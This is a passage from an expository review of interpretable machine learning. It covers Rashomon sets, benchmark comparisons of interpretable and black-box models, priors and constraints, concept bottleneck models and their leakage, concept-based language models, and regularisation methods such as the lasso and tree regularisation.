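$$L(f) - \hat L(f) \;\le\; \frac{2}{3n}\log\frac{K}{\delta} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{K}{\delta}}.$$

Here $L(f)$ is the error rate on all cases, $n$ is the number of training cases, $K$ is the number of good models and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance among them. With 1,000 past loans, a million good models and $\delta = 0.05$, the two variances above give limits of about 5 and 9 percentage points. The noisier data therefore allow a much larger gap between a model's error rate on the training cases and its error rate on all cases.

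A careful analyst will notice this gap on held-back data and switch to simpler models. Semenova and colleagues simulated this by adding noise to four real datasets and using held-back data to choose how many levels of questions a greedy tree should have. The best number of levels fell as the noise increased.

Finally, good models make up a larger share of a simpler family. The researchers call this share the Rashomon ratio. On 14 datasets, it fell as they raised the maximum tree depth from one level to seven, because each extra level adds bad trees faster than good ones. So an analyst who has moved to a simpler family has many good models, some of which may be even simpler.

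A high Rashomon ratio alone cannot show that simple models match complex ones, because it compares each model only with the best of its own family. A family of uniformly useless models would have a ratio of 100%. The evidence has to come from the held-back data, on which the simpler family must predict at least as well as the complex one. The path therefore leads to simple models only where simplifying improves predictions on new cases. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. In one, they reversed up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets, and the number of good four-level trees rose on average.

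### What counts as simple

Breiman and Rudin disagree partly because they mean different things by "simple". Rudin suggests that Breiman meant linear models and greedy trees. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, but the B was for greedy trees, and computers in his day could not search for the best small tree. Rudin counts as simple any model that fits on a sheet of paper, including optimised trees and GAMs. This difference matters for accuracy because, for example, a GAM can represent how the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, while a linear model cannot.

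Rudin and colleagues do accept a narrower trade-off. They say that accuracy almost always suffers when a model becomes sparse enough, particularly when it is extremely small. But they claim that a model is usually readable well before it becomes that sparse.

### How interpretable models compare with one another

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is the broadest test of interpretable models so far. The researchers ran nine methods on 137 regression datasets, where the model predicts a quantity, and seven methods on 79 classification datasets, where it predicts one of two classes. They count these as 16 methods, although four kinds of model appear in both groups. They left out synthetic datasets, many of which come from exact physical equations and could have favoured methods that search for formulas. Each method had up to 50 attempts at finding good settings, and the greedy trees were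 limited to six levels.

For regression, they scored the models by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The rankings formed three groups:

| Group | Methods |
|---|---|
| Best | Explainable boosting machines |
| Middle | Symbolic regression; GAMs built from small neural networks (IGANN); polynomial regression with the lasso |
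| Lowest | Linear regression; the lasso; generalised linear models; greedy decision trees; nearest neighbours |

The nearest-neighbour method predicts from the most similar past cases. Explainable boosting machines had the best average rank, but their scores were not statistically significantly better than those of symbolic regression. The ranking changed little when the researchers left a quarter of the range of outcomes out of training and tested on that quarter, though greedy trees and polynomial regression fell in the ranking.

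For classification they used the F1 score, which combines two rates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 borrowers default, and a model flags 80 borrowers, of whom 60 do default. Its precision is 60/80 = 0.75, the share of its warnings that were right. Its recall is 60/100 = 0.60, the share of defaulters it caught. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67.$$

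A model that never flags anyone would be right about 90% of these borrowers, but it would catch no defaulters and its F1 would be 0.

There was no stable ranking for classification. Explainable boosting machines had a slight lead, and naive Bayes, which treats the features as unrelated within each class, did badly. The other methods overlapped in performance. The researchers then tried to predict the best method from a dataset's size, balance and other properties. This worked reasonably well for regression but hardly at all for classification, so they advise training several classifiers and comparing them.

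The lasso used far fewer features than ordinary linear regression with no significant loss of accuracy. Optimal sparse trees, built by a later version of GOSDT, had far fewer nodes than greedy trees and predicted about as well, though the greedy trees did slightly better. Symbolic regression did very well on small datasets but less well on large ones. The researchers suspected that it had run out of time, so they tripled its time limit on ten large datasets, but this made almost no difference. Its formulas had stayed short however much data there was, and the researchers concluded that its penalty on length was probably too strict. If so, insisting on simplicity did reduce accuracy on datasets that could have supported a more complicated formula.

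GOSDT, which produced the smaller trees, also took about a hundred times as long to train as the greedy method. IGANN was the slowest method on both tasks, apart from symbolic regression, which the researchers let run to the limit of 300 seconds. Linear regression, the lasso, greedy trees and nearest neighbours were all fast. Every method ran on a single processor core, and the researchers think that IGANN would run much faster on a graphics processor.

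The benchmark includes no black-box models, so it cannot show how much accuracy a person gives up by choosing an interpretable one. It does show that for regression this amount depends heavily on which interpretable model they choose.

### Measuring the gap

Kruschel and colleagues made that comparison in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), concentrating on GAMs. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes their results as strong evidence against a trade-off, but notes that the study used few datasets and left out other important kinds of interpretable model.

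*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) also found little difference between an interpretable model, the explainable boosting machine, and several black boxes. On survey data, the boosting machine scored 0.8430. Two programs that combine many small decision trees scored 0.8430 and 0.8439, a neural network 0.8432, and TabICL, a large pretrained model for tables, 0.8440. The largest difference is 0.001, and the researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences of less than 0.005 as unimportant. Rudin would expect a tie on this kind of problem, because disease is hard to predict from a survey.

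Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, did find a gap in AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of true cases a model catches against its false-alarm rate. The AUC is also the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. Unlike F1, the AUC does not depend on where the lender sets the cut-off between approval and refusal.

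Averaged over eight classification datasets, the results were:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| GAM with one curve per feature | 0.900 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |

Out of 1,000 such pairs of borrowers, the GAM would put 100 in the wrong order and the black boxes 83 on average. Whether 17 pairs matter depends on the use. The gap could be larger in practice, because a developer would normally keep the best of the four black boxes, which may score higher than their average. It could also be smaller, because this GAM had no terms for pairs of features. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to effects that depend on several features at once, and an explainable boosting machine could capture some of those.

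Selbæk and Hammer think their results favour keeping the black box and explaining it. They used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features, to draw one curve per feature, and then made predictions by adding up the curves. These predictions had an AUC of 0.895, almost as good as the GAM's, so in their view the explanation conveys nearly as much about the task as an interpretable model would. But across their 13 real datasets, the SHAP curves accounted for only about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions. A GAM's curves describe it exactly, because it makes its predictions by adding them up.

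The gap also varies a great deal between datasets. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, compared several models on seven well-known tabular datasets using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. The table below compares XGBoost, a black box that adds up the predictions of many small trees, with the better of logistic regression and a single decision tree on each dataset.

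| Task | XGBoost | Better simple model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a bank customer leave? | 0.750 | 0.735 (tree) | 0.015 |
| Is a borrower a bad risk? | 0.716 | 0.701 (logistic regression) | 0.015 |
| Does a person have a high income? | 0.815 | 0.787 (tree) | 0.028 |
| Is an email spam? | 0.957 | 0.921 (logistic regression) | 0.036 |
| How acceptable is a car? | 0.974 | 0.932 (tree) | 0.042 |
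| What type of forest grows here? | 0.942 | 0.844 (tree) | 0.098 |
| Which phase of a gesture is this? | 0.638 | 0.448 (tree) | 0.190 |

The gap is negligible on the first two tasks, since scores in this study varied between repeated runs by a standard deviation of up to 0.032. It is far too large to ignore on the last two. The comparison disadvantages interpretable models because it includes neither GAMs nor optimised trees. On forest types, logistic regression scored only 0.476 and the single tree 0.844, so the choice between two simple models affected the score more than the choice between a simple model and a black box.

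Elhadri and colleagues' own model, XNNTab, closes much of the gap, scoring 0.634 on gestures and 0.878 on forests. It combines a neural network with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few learned features. The prediction is a weighted sum of those features, and a separate program looks for a short rule to describe each one.

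Elhadri and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they call XNNTab fully interpretable. They acknowledge that they derive the rules after training and that some features have no rule. A rule may also describe only part of what activates its feature. In the income model, one rule describes women aged 18 or under who work at most 24 hours a week, and it covers 24% of the cases that strongly activate its feature. On the forest data, a single decision uses 115 active features on average, which may be too many for a person to follow. XNNTab does show that a network can base its predictions on sparse features with little loss of accuracy.

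GAMs can have a milder form of this problem. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, observes that the surfaces explainable boosting machines learn for pairs of features are often too irregular to interpret or check against expert knowledge. His alternative restricts every surface to a simple bell shape. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as GAMs without pairs and nearly as accurate as GAMs with them. So some of the accuracy in the comparisons above may come from models that are interpretable in form but hard to read in practice, and making them readable may slightly reduce their accuracy.

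All these tests use fixed datasets, and Rudin and colleagues argue that they therefore miss one way interpretability improves accuracy. From 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' notes and cable records dating back to the 1880s. More complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But the power engineers could read the logistic regression model, and their comments helped Rudin's team correct the data and redefine the problem, which improved the predictions. This is one team's experience, and a black box might have benefited from the corrected data too, but a benchmark on fixed data cannot measure this kind of gain.

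### Images, sound and text

The case for simple models is much weaker for raw data such as pixels, where a single input means almost nothing by itself, unlike a borrower's debt ratio. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage here. Rudin adds that such problems are hardly noisy, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Noise is therefore no reason to simplify the model, and "unimaginably complex" networks dominate vision and language.

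In 2021, Rudin and colleagues nevertheless argued that interpretable networks could match black boxes even on the hardest image benchmarks, but they were using a different standard of interpretability. Some of these networks classify an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images, much as an estate agent justifies a price by pointing to similar houses. A person can judge whether the comparison makes sense but cannot work through the calculation that selected it, which they could do with a scorecard.

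Noise cannot be the whole explanation, however. Language models predict the next word, a task that is noisy by Rudin's definition because many words could follow the same text, yet very large networks do it far better than small models. Rudin's argument also requires that simple functions can come close to the complex ones, and they evidently cannot do so for language.

The same condition may explain the gesture data. The gap there was the largest of the seven, although XGBoost's score was the lowest, which might suggest a lot of noise and therefore a small gap. The data are in a table, but they probably have more in common with video than with a loan application, because the columns record the speed and acceleration of a person's hands and wrists from moment to moment, and it is hard to tell much about the gesture from one such number.

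## How is prior knowledge built into a model, and what if it is wrong?

Prior knowledge can enter a model as a soft belief, which enough data can overturn, or as a hard constraint, which data cannot change. A soft belief is a probability distribution over possible models. A hard constraint may be a required shape for a curve, a law of physics, or a list of named concepts that the model has to use. Both kinds help most when data are scarce, which is also when a wrong belief does the most harm. A wrong constraint continues to do harm however much data the model receives.

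### A wrong belief, with ten patients and with a thousand

Suppose doctors believe that about 10% of patients with a certain illness die of it. They can express this as a Beta(2, 18) distribution, from a standard family of distributions for proportions. It has the same effect as 20 imaginary patients, 2 of whom died. Statisticians call such imaginary cases pseudocounts. If the doctors then observe $n$ real patients and $k$ of them die, the new estimate is

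$$\frac{2+k}{20+n}.$$

Suppose the belief is wrong and nobody dies. After 10 patients the estimate is 2/30, or 6.7%, and after 1,000 patients it is 2/1,020, or 0.2%. If the doctors had instead imposed a hard constraint that the risk must be at least 5%, the estimate would still be at least 5% after a million patients without a death.

The table compares this estimate with the plain share of patients who died. It gives the typical error of each (the square root of the average squared error over many samples) in percentage points, for true death rates of 10% and 0.2%.

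| Patients | Estimate | Error if the true rate is 10% | Error if the true rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | With the prior | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| 10 | Plain share | 9.5 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | With the prior | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | Plain share | 0.95 | 0.14 |

With ten patients, a correct prior removes two-thirds of the error, while a wrong one more than quadruples it. With a thousand patients, the prior changes the error by at most 0.1 percentage points, although an error of 0.24 points is still large when the true rate is 0.2%.

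The more confidently the doctors state a belief, the more data it takes to change it. A Beta(200, 1,800) prior also has an average of 10%, but it counts as 2,000 imaginary patients. After 1,000 real patients without a death, the estimate would still be 6.7%.

### Rule lists of an expected length

Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, put a prior on whole models. Their Bayesian rule lists resemble the lists that CORELS finds, but each rule gives a probability. One list predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic:

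1. If the passenger was an adult man, the probability of survival is 21%.
2. Otherwise, if the passenger travelled in third class, it is 44%.
3. Otherwise, if the passenger travelled in first class, it is 96%.
4. Otherwise, it is 88%.

The percentages come from counting passengers, after adding one imaginary survivor and one imaginary death to each rule.

The user chooses the expected number of rules, $\lambda$, and the expected number of conditions in each rule, $\eta$. The prior probability that a list has $m$ rules is proportional to $\lambda^m/m!$, which is a Poisson distribution. The number of conditions in each rule also has a Poisson prior, with $\eta$ in place of $\lambda$. The candidate rules come from a ready-made set, as in CORELS, and those with the same number of conditions are equally probable.

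To see how strongly this favours short lists, suppose that $\lambda$ is 3 and there are 100 candidate rules with one condition each. We have a list of three rules and consider adding a particular fourth. A length of four is 3/4 as probable as a length of three, and the new rule is one of 97 that remain, so the longer list starts out about 129 times less probable. To become as probable as the shorter list, it must make the observed outcomes about 129 times more probable. A useful rule rarely does this with 20 patients but easily does with several thousand, because the evidence from each patient multiplies. Enough data can therefore correct a user's expectation of too few rules. Doubling $\lambda$ to 6 only halves the required factor, because most of it comes from the number of candidates.

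There are too many lists to examine them all, so the program explores them at random. It repeatedly moves, adds or removes a rule, then keeps or rejects the change so that it visits lists in proportion to their posterior probability. Letham and colleagues used it to predict strokes among 12,586 patients with an irregular heartbeat, with 4,148 possible features. They report that the resulting list was more accurate than CHADS₂, a widely used clinical points score, and as easy to read. The designers of CHADS₂ calibrated it on only 1,733 patients.

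### A prior measured on people

A prior that favours short lists assumes that people find them easier. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, measured how easy people found each model instead. They showed people a decision tree and the details of one case, and timed how long it took them to work out the tree's prediction. The prior probability of a tree rises as the average time falls:

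$$p(M) \propto \text{average over cases of } (\text{time limit} - \text{mean response time}).$$

Every value of this prior requires a user study, so the researchers kept the number of studies small. For each dataset, they trained 500 trees and kept those above an accuracy threshold. They tested people on one tree, used a statistical model to predict response times for similar trees, and used those predictions to choose the next tree to test.

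After ten rounds, response times had fallen on both datasets tested with people. The search arrived at trees with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths on data about poisonous mushrooms, but at trees with the fewest features on census data. A developer who had picked one measure of simplicity beforehand could therefore have picked the wrong one. In simulations, the best tree by one measure often ranked low by another.

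The participants were machine learning researchers, because online workers' times had varied too much in a pilot study. Lage and colleagues recommend running such studies with the people who will use the model. Speed is also a narrow measure, since it does not show whether people would notice a model's mistakes, which the apartment-pricing experiments tested.

### Shapes, laws and symmetries

A lender may require that predicted risk never falls as debt rises. In a logistic regression this fixes the sign of one weight, and in a GAM the curve for debt can never turn down. A simple way to fit such a curve is to merge neighbouring groups that break the order. Suppose four debt bands contain equal numbers of borrowers, with default rates of 4%, 7%, 6% and 12%. The two middle bands are in the wrong order, so the method gives both the average, 6.5%. If the dip was only noise, this is a better estimate.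 Either way, no applicant can now improve their score by borrowing more.

Now suppose that people without any debt really are riskier, perhaps because many of them have never had credit, and that the rates are 9%, 4%, 6% and 12%. Merging the first two bands gives 6.5%, which is above the third band's 6%, so the method merges all three and gives each 6.3%. The lender then underestimates the risk for people without debt and overestimates it for people with a little. Data from another million loans would not correct this, but it would make the error easier to spot if the lender also fitted a curve without the constraint.

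However, a constraint can be right even when the data contradict it. A pneumonia model learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk of death, and doctors had to overrule it.

Developers can also write a law of physics into a neural network. Consider a network that predicts how a pendulum moves. It can output a single number, the energy $H$, for each position $q$ and momentum $p$, and leave the motion to Hamilton's equations:

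$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}.$$

Whatever the weights are, the energy stays constant along the predicted path, because

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = 0.$$

This is slightly wrong for a real pendulum, because friction slows it down and the model predicts that it will swing for ever. A developer can add a term for friction, or can penalise predictions that break the law instead of ruling them out.

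Symmetries can also be built into a model. An image network usually applies the same small grid of weights at every position, so it detects an edge equally well anywhere in the image. A three-by-three grid has 9 weights. If the layer's input and output were both 100 by 100 pixels, giving every pair of input and output pixels a separate weight would take 100 million weights, and the layer would need far more images to train. But a symmetry can be wrong for the task, as when a network that must read digits gives the same answer after an image is rotated by 180 degrees, and so cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9.

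None of this makes a network readable. A person gains one reliable fact about its behaviour, and the weights remain as obscure as before.

### Concepts that the model must predict first

A concept bottleneck model goes further towards readability by predicting a set of named concepts from the input and basing its answer on those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this older idea for deep networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tried it on two tasks. One model grades arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. The other identifies 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs using 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

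Let $g$ be the part that goes from the input $x$ to the concepts, and $f$ the part that goes from the concepts to the answer, so that the prediction is $f(g(x))$. A developer who has data with concept labels $c$ and correct answers $y$ can train the two parts in three ways:

- independently, where $f$ learns from the concept labels that people supplied;
- sequentially, where $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from the predictions of $g$;
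- jointly, by minimising one sum:

$$\text{Loss}_y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j \text{Loss}_j\big(g_j(x), c_j\big).$$

When $\lambda$ is small, joint training can alter the concepts to suit the answer. Koh and colleagues compared all three with an ordinary network:

| Training | Knee error (severity runs from 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
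| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using the concepts made predictions no worse on the knee X-rays but lowered accuracy on the birds by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the X-rays also did as well as the ordinary network trained on all of them. Radiologists use these same concepts to grade the knees, so the prior knowledge there was as good as it could be.

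For linear models, Koh and colleagues worked out how much concepts can help. Take $d$ input features and $k$ concepts, and let $r$ be the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the answer. As the training set grows, the avoidable error of an independent bottleneck, as a share of the ordinary model's, is at most

$$\frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}.$$

With 10 concepts, 1,000 features and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the answer, this is 0.1. With equal noise, it is about 0.5. The result assumes that the answer depends on the input through the listed concepts.

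Good concepts can also protect a model from shortcuts. The researchers pasted images of each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. Several species share each concept, so the concept appeared against several backgrounds and the models relied less on the background.

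### Correcting a concept

If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change that concept's score, and $f$ recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded labels. Correcting two concepts reduced the error in the knee grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, because its $f$ had learned from true labels. But a joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ got slightly worse when it received the true concepts.

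Real people often miss mistakes that a simulated expert would always notice. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 363 people to spot fraudulent emails and 342 others to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and those who had a model's help received a wrong answer from it on two of them. The table gives people's accuracy.

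| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

The three kinds of help did not differ significantly on either task. People were more likely to change wrong concepts than right ones. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones, and they were correct on 88% of the items where they changed something, compared with 79% of the others. With the emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, but this did not improve their accuracy. Judging whether an email creates time pressure is more subjective than seeing whether a sparrow has a striped chest.

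About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, which is significantly better than with the model's answer alone. However, the people who changed concepts may simply have been more motivated.

### When a concept score means more than its name

The joint model that got worse with true concepts had learned scores that did not mean quite what their names suggested. Researchers call this leakage: a concept score carries information about the answer that the concept itself does not contain. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines its amount as

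$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c),$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the answer $y$, $c$ is the set of yes-or-no concepts and $\hat c$ is the set of probabilities that the model gives them.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, produced an extreme case of leakage. They used handwritten digits, half of them odd, and removed every 4 and 5. Their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were false for every remaining picture, so a model that used only the meaning of the concepts would be right about odd or even half the time. They trained the concept part first, without reference to odd and even, and then trained a second network to tell odd from even using its scores, which it did correctly 69% of the time. In the formula, the uncertainty about the answer given the concepts is 1 bit,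 and 69% accuracy means that the scores removed at least 0.1 bits of it.

A score for "is a 4" reflects how much a picture looks like a 4, which varies even among digits that are not 4s, and the second network used this variation. Rounding every score to yes or no removes much of this information, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry a good deal of information.

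Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another test, the task was to predict whether at least two of three quantities were positive, but there were concept labels for only two of them. A network given the true labels for those two reached an AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck model reached 0.999, because training had put information about the third quantity into its scores for the two labelled concepts. Anyone who read that model's weights would misjudge how much each concept mattered.

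In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that this is a flaw in the design, because training a score to predict a concept doesn't prevent it from carrying other information. They add a penalty on any information in the score that is irrelevant to its concept.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is necessary. People can rarely list every concept a task needs, and a strict bottleneck with an incomplete list imposes a hard constraint that is wrong. On the bird photographs with only 22 concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while one with 500 additional unnamed activations identified 73.3%.

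Such models often do not respond to corrections, because they can get the same information from the unnamed part. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore added a penalty for errors that remain once every named concept has its true value. The leaky model then responded well to corrections and gave weight to much the same concepts as the strict model. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species, compared with 2.0 without the penalty and 4.5 between two strict models that differed only in their random starting points.

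This makes a good case for leakage where people want accurate answers that they can correct. It is less convincing in defending the explanations, because about 26 percentage points of accuracy came from unnamed activations. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial, and replies that a strict model with an incomplete list of concepts also explains only part of the task. But in a truly strict model the concepts determine the prediction, even when it is wrong. Someone checking a model for discrimination may need that more than the extra accuracy.

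Leakage is still common in models that take their concepts from other AI systems instead of human labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests whether accuracy falls to chance when the concepts lose their proper meaning. Its own model passed, but an existing model of this kind leaked strongly because its final layer could infer the image's class from the exact values of the concept scores.

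### Language models built on concepts

Concept bottlenecks came late to language models. *From Found to Designed* (2026), a position paper, cites 2025 work by Sun and colleagues as an early case of building concepts into a large language model's core structure. Since no list of concepts covers everything people write about, designers usually let the model carry other information too. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one design that adds a separate channel for this information and trains the model to remove concept information from that channel.

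The largest test so far is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they built it. They first used AI to extract more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. The model turns its internal activity into three parts just before it chooses a token. The score for a candidate token $y$ is

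$$\text{score}(y) = w_y \cdot a + w_y \cdot b + w_y \cdot \varepsilon,$$

where $a$ comes from the named concepts, $b$ from three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learned for itself, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The vector $w_y$ holds the output weights for that token. The sum is exact, so one can calculate how much each concept added to the score.

On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6:

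| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 6 points, or 11%, behind. They are also fairly old, released between 2023 and early 2025. But their developers used 2 to 16 times as much computation, on different data, so the gap does not show how much the concepts alone reduce performance. Madsen and colleagues tested this by training smaller models with and without concepts. They conclude that the concepts reduce performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. The comparisons are hard to interpret for the smallest models, because the concept part made up 89% of the smallest one's weights, compared with about 4% of Steerling-8B's.

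In trials with models of about a billion weights, the researchers made the bottleneck stricter by removing the remainder $\varepsilon$, but the models lost so much capability that the researchers restored it. In the finished base model, concepts account for 87.6% of the size of the contributions to a token's score. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, so the share that a person can read by name is smaller.

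The researchers showed people the words most typical of a concept, and 55% of responses rated the words as forming a recognisable idea, while 17% rated them as incoherent. People then rated the AI's names for the concepts fairly highly, at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones during the main training run, which gave the model less opportunity to store other information in the scores. They also penalised correlation between the named and unnamed parts. The correlation still rose sharply in the last third of the run, but a revised penalty in a second stage of training reduced it by 19%. A low correlation means that the unnamed part does not duplicate the named one, but it does not rule out the leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found, where the named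 scores themselves carry extra information.

A person can also correct the model while it runs, by strengthening or suppressing a concept. This worked poorly after the main training run. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them, and the text got worse. An AI judge scored the text from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and for quality. Strengthening a concept scored 1.07 and 0.97, while asking for it in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. The second stage of training included training the model to respond to such changes, and the scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06. Combined into one figure, these scores give 1.15, about the same as prompting had achieved on the earlier version of the model.

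## What can regularisation do for interpretability?

Regularisation can keep down a number that tends to be high when a model is hard to read, such as the count of its features. Unlike a concept bottleneck, it doesn't need a list of concepts before training starts. Developers have penalised a model's weights, the size of the decision tree that would imitate it, the inputs it relies on and the connections inside it. However, the penalised number can fall without the model becoming any easier to understand.

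### One weight and two penalties

Suppose that the data alone would give a weight $w$ in the lending model the value $a$. Near its lowest point the loss is roughly a parabola, so we can write it as $\tfrac12(w-a)^2$. The lasso adds a penalty on the absolute value of the weight, and ridge regression adds one on its square:

$$\tfrac12(w-a)^2 + \lambda|w| \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tfrac12(w-a)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2.$$

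The minimum of the ridge total is where its slope, $w - a + \lambda w$, equals zero. This gives

$$w = \frac{a}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, ridge divides every weight by 1.5. A value of 0.8 becomes 0.53 and a value of 0.3 becomes 0.2.

For the lasso, the slope at any positive $w$ is $w - a + \lambda$, which is zero at $w = a - \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a value of 0.8 therefore becomes 0.3. If $a$ is 0.3, the slope is $w + 0.2$ at every positive $w$ and $w - 0.8$ at every negative $w$, so the total rises as the weight moves away from zero in either direction. The minimum is therefore exactly zero, and the feature drops out of the model.

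Ridge keeps any feature that improves the fit at all, because its penalty is almost flat near zero. The lasso penalty rises by 0.5 per unit of weight, starting from zero, so a feature that improves the fit by less than 0.5 per unit gets no weight.

The lasso also shrinks the weights it keeps, here from 0.8 to 0.3, and a reader could mistake the 0.3 for the strength of the effect in the data. A penalty on the number of non-zero weights, like the one in RiskSLIM, does not shrink them. Setting a weight to zero raises the loss by $\tfrac12a^2$, which is 0.32 for the larger value and 0.045 for the smaller. If the penalty is 0.125 per non-zero weight, the model keeps the larger weight at 0.8 and drops the smaller. Penalising the number of non-zero weights makes the search much harder, so many people use the lasso to choose the features and then refit the model without a penalty.

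The lasso's list of features can mislead when two features are nearly the same, such as late payments in the past year and in the past two years. Suppose they are identical and the data would give them a combined weight of 0.8. The lasso reduces the total to 0.3 but does not determine how the two features share it. In real data, small chance differences determine which one the lasso keeps. Ridge gives each feature 0.32, because splitting a total weight equally minimises the sum of squares. So a feature may be related to repayment even if the lasso leaves it out.

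### Penalising the size of an imitation

A neural network may still be unreadable after nine-tenths of its weights are removed. In 2018, Mike Wu, Finale Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed tree regularisation, a more direct penalty based on the size of the decision tree that imitates the network.

At any point in training, one can run the network on the training data, fit a tree to its predictions, and count how many questions the tree asks about an average case. If 70% of applicants get an answer after one question and 30% after two, the average is 1.3. Training then minimises

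$$\text{Loss}(W) + \lambda\,\Omega(W),$$

where $W$ stands for the network's weights and $\Omega(W)$ is the average number of questions.

Training adjusts each weight by calculating how a tiny change in it would affect the total. This does not work for $\Omega$, because a tiny change usually leaves the tree unchanged and occasionally alters it abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate $\Omega$ from the first network's weights. They made its training examples by fitting real trees at many stages of the first network's training. The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so ordinary training can reduce it.

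The method was tested on medical records of patients with sepsis and HIV, among other data. When the decision trees that imitated the networks had to be small, networks trained with this method generally predicted better than those trained with penalties on the weights.

The tree is still a surrogate, so the objections that Rudin and colleagues raise against surrogates apply. The penalty makes the tree smaller without guaranteeing its fidelity. A network could in principle have a low penalty while making fine distinctions that the tree-fitting program fails to pick up. But the penalty makes a good surrogate more likely, because training moves the network towards behaviour that a small tree can describe.

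### Penalising the wrong reasons

A person may not know what a good model looks like but still know which inputs it should ignore. In 2017 Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez turned such knowledge into a penalty in *Right for the Right Reasons*. In simplified form, their method minimises

$$\text{Loss} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_j A_{ij}\left(\frac{\partial s(x_i)}{\partial x_{ij}}\right)^2.$$

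Here $s(x_i)$ is the model's score for example $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if a person has marked feature $j$ as irrelevant to that example and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the score would change if the feature changed slightly. In a linear model the derivative is the feature's weight, so the method amounts to ridge regression on the marked features. In a neural network the derivative varies between examples, which lets a person mark the background of each photograph separately.

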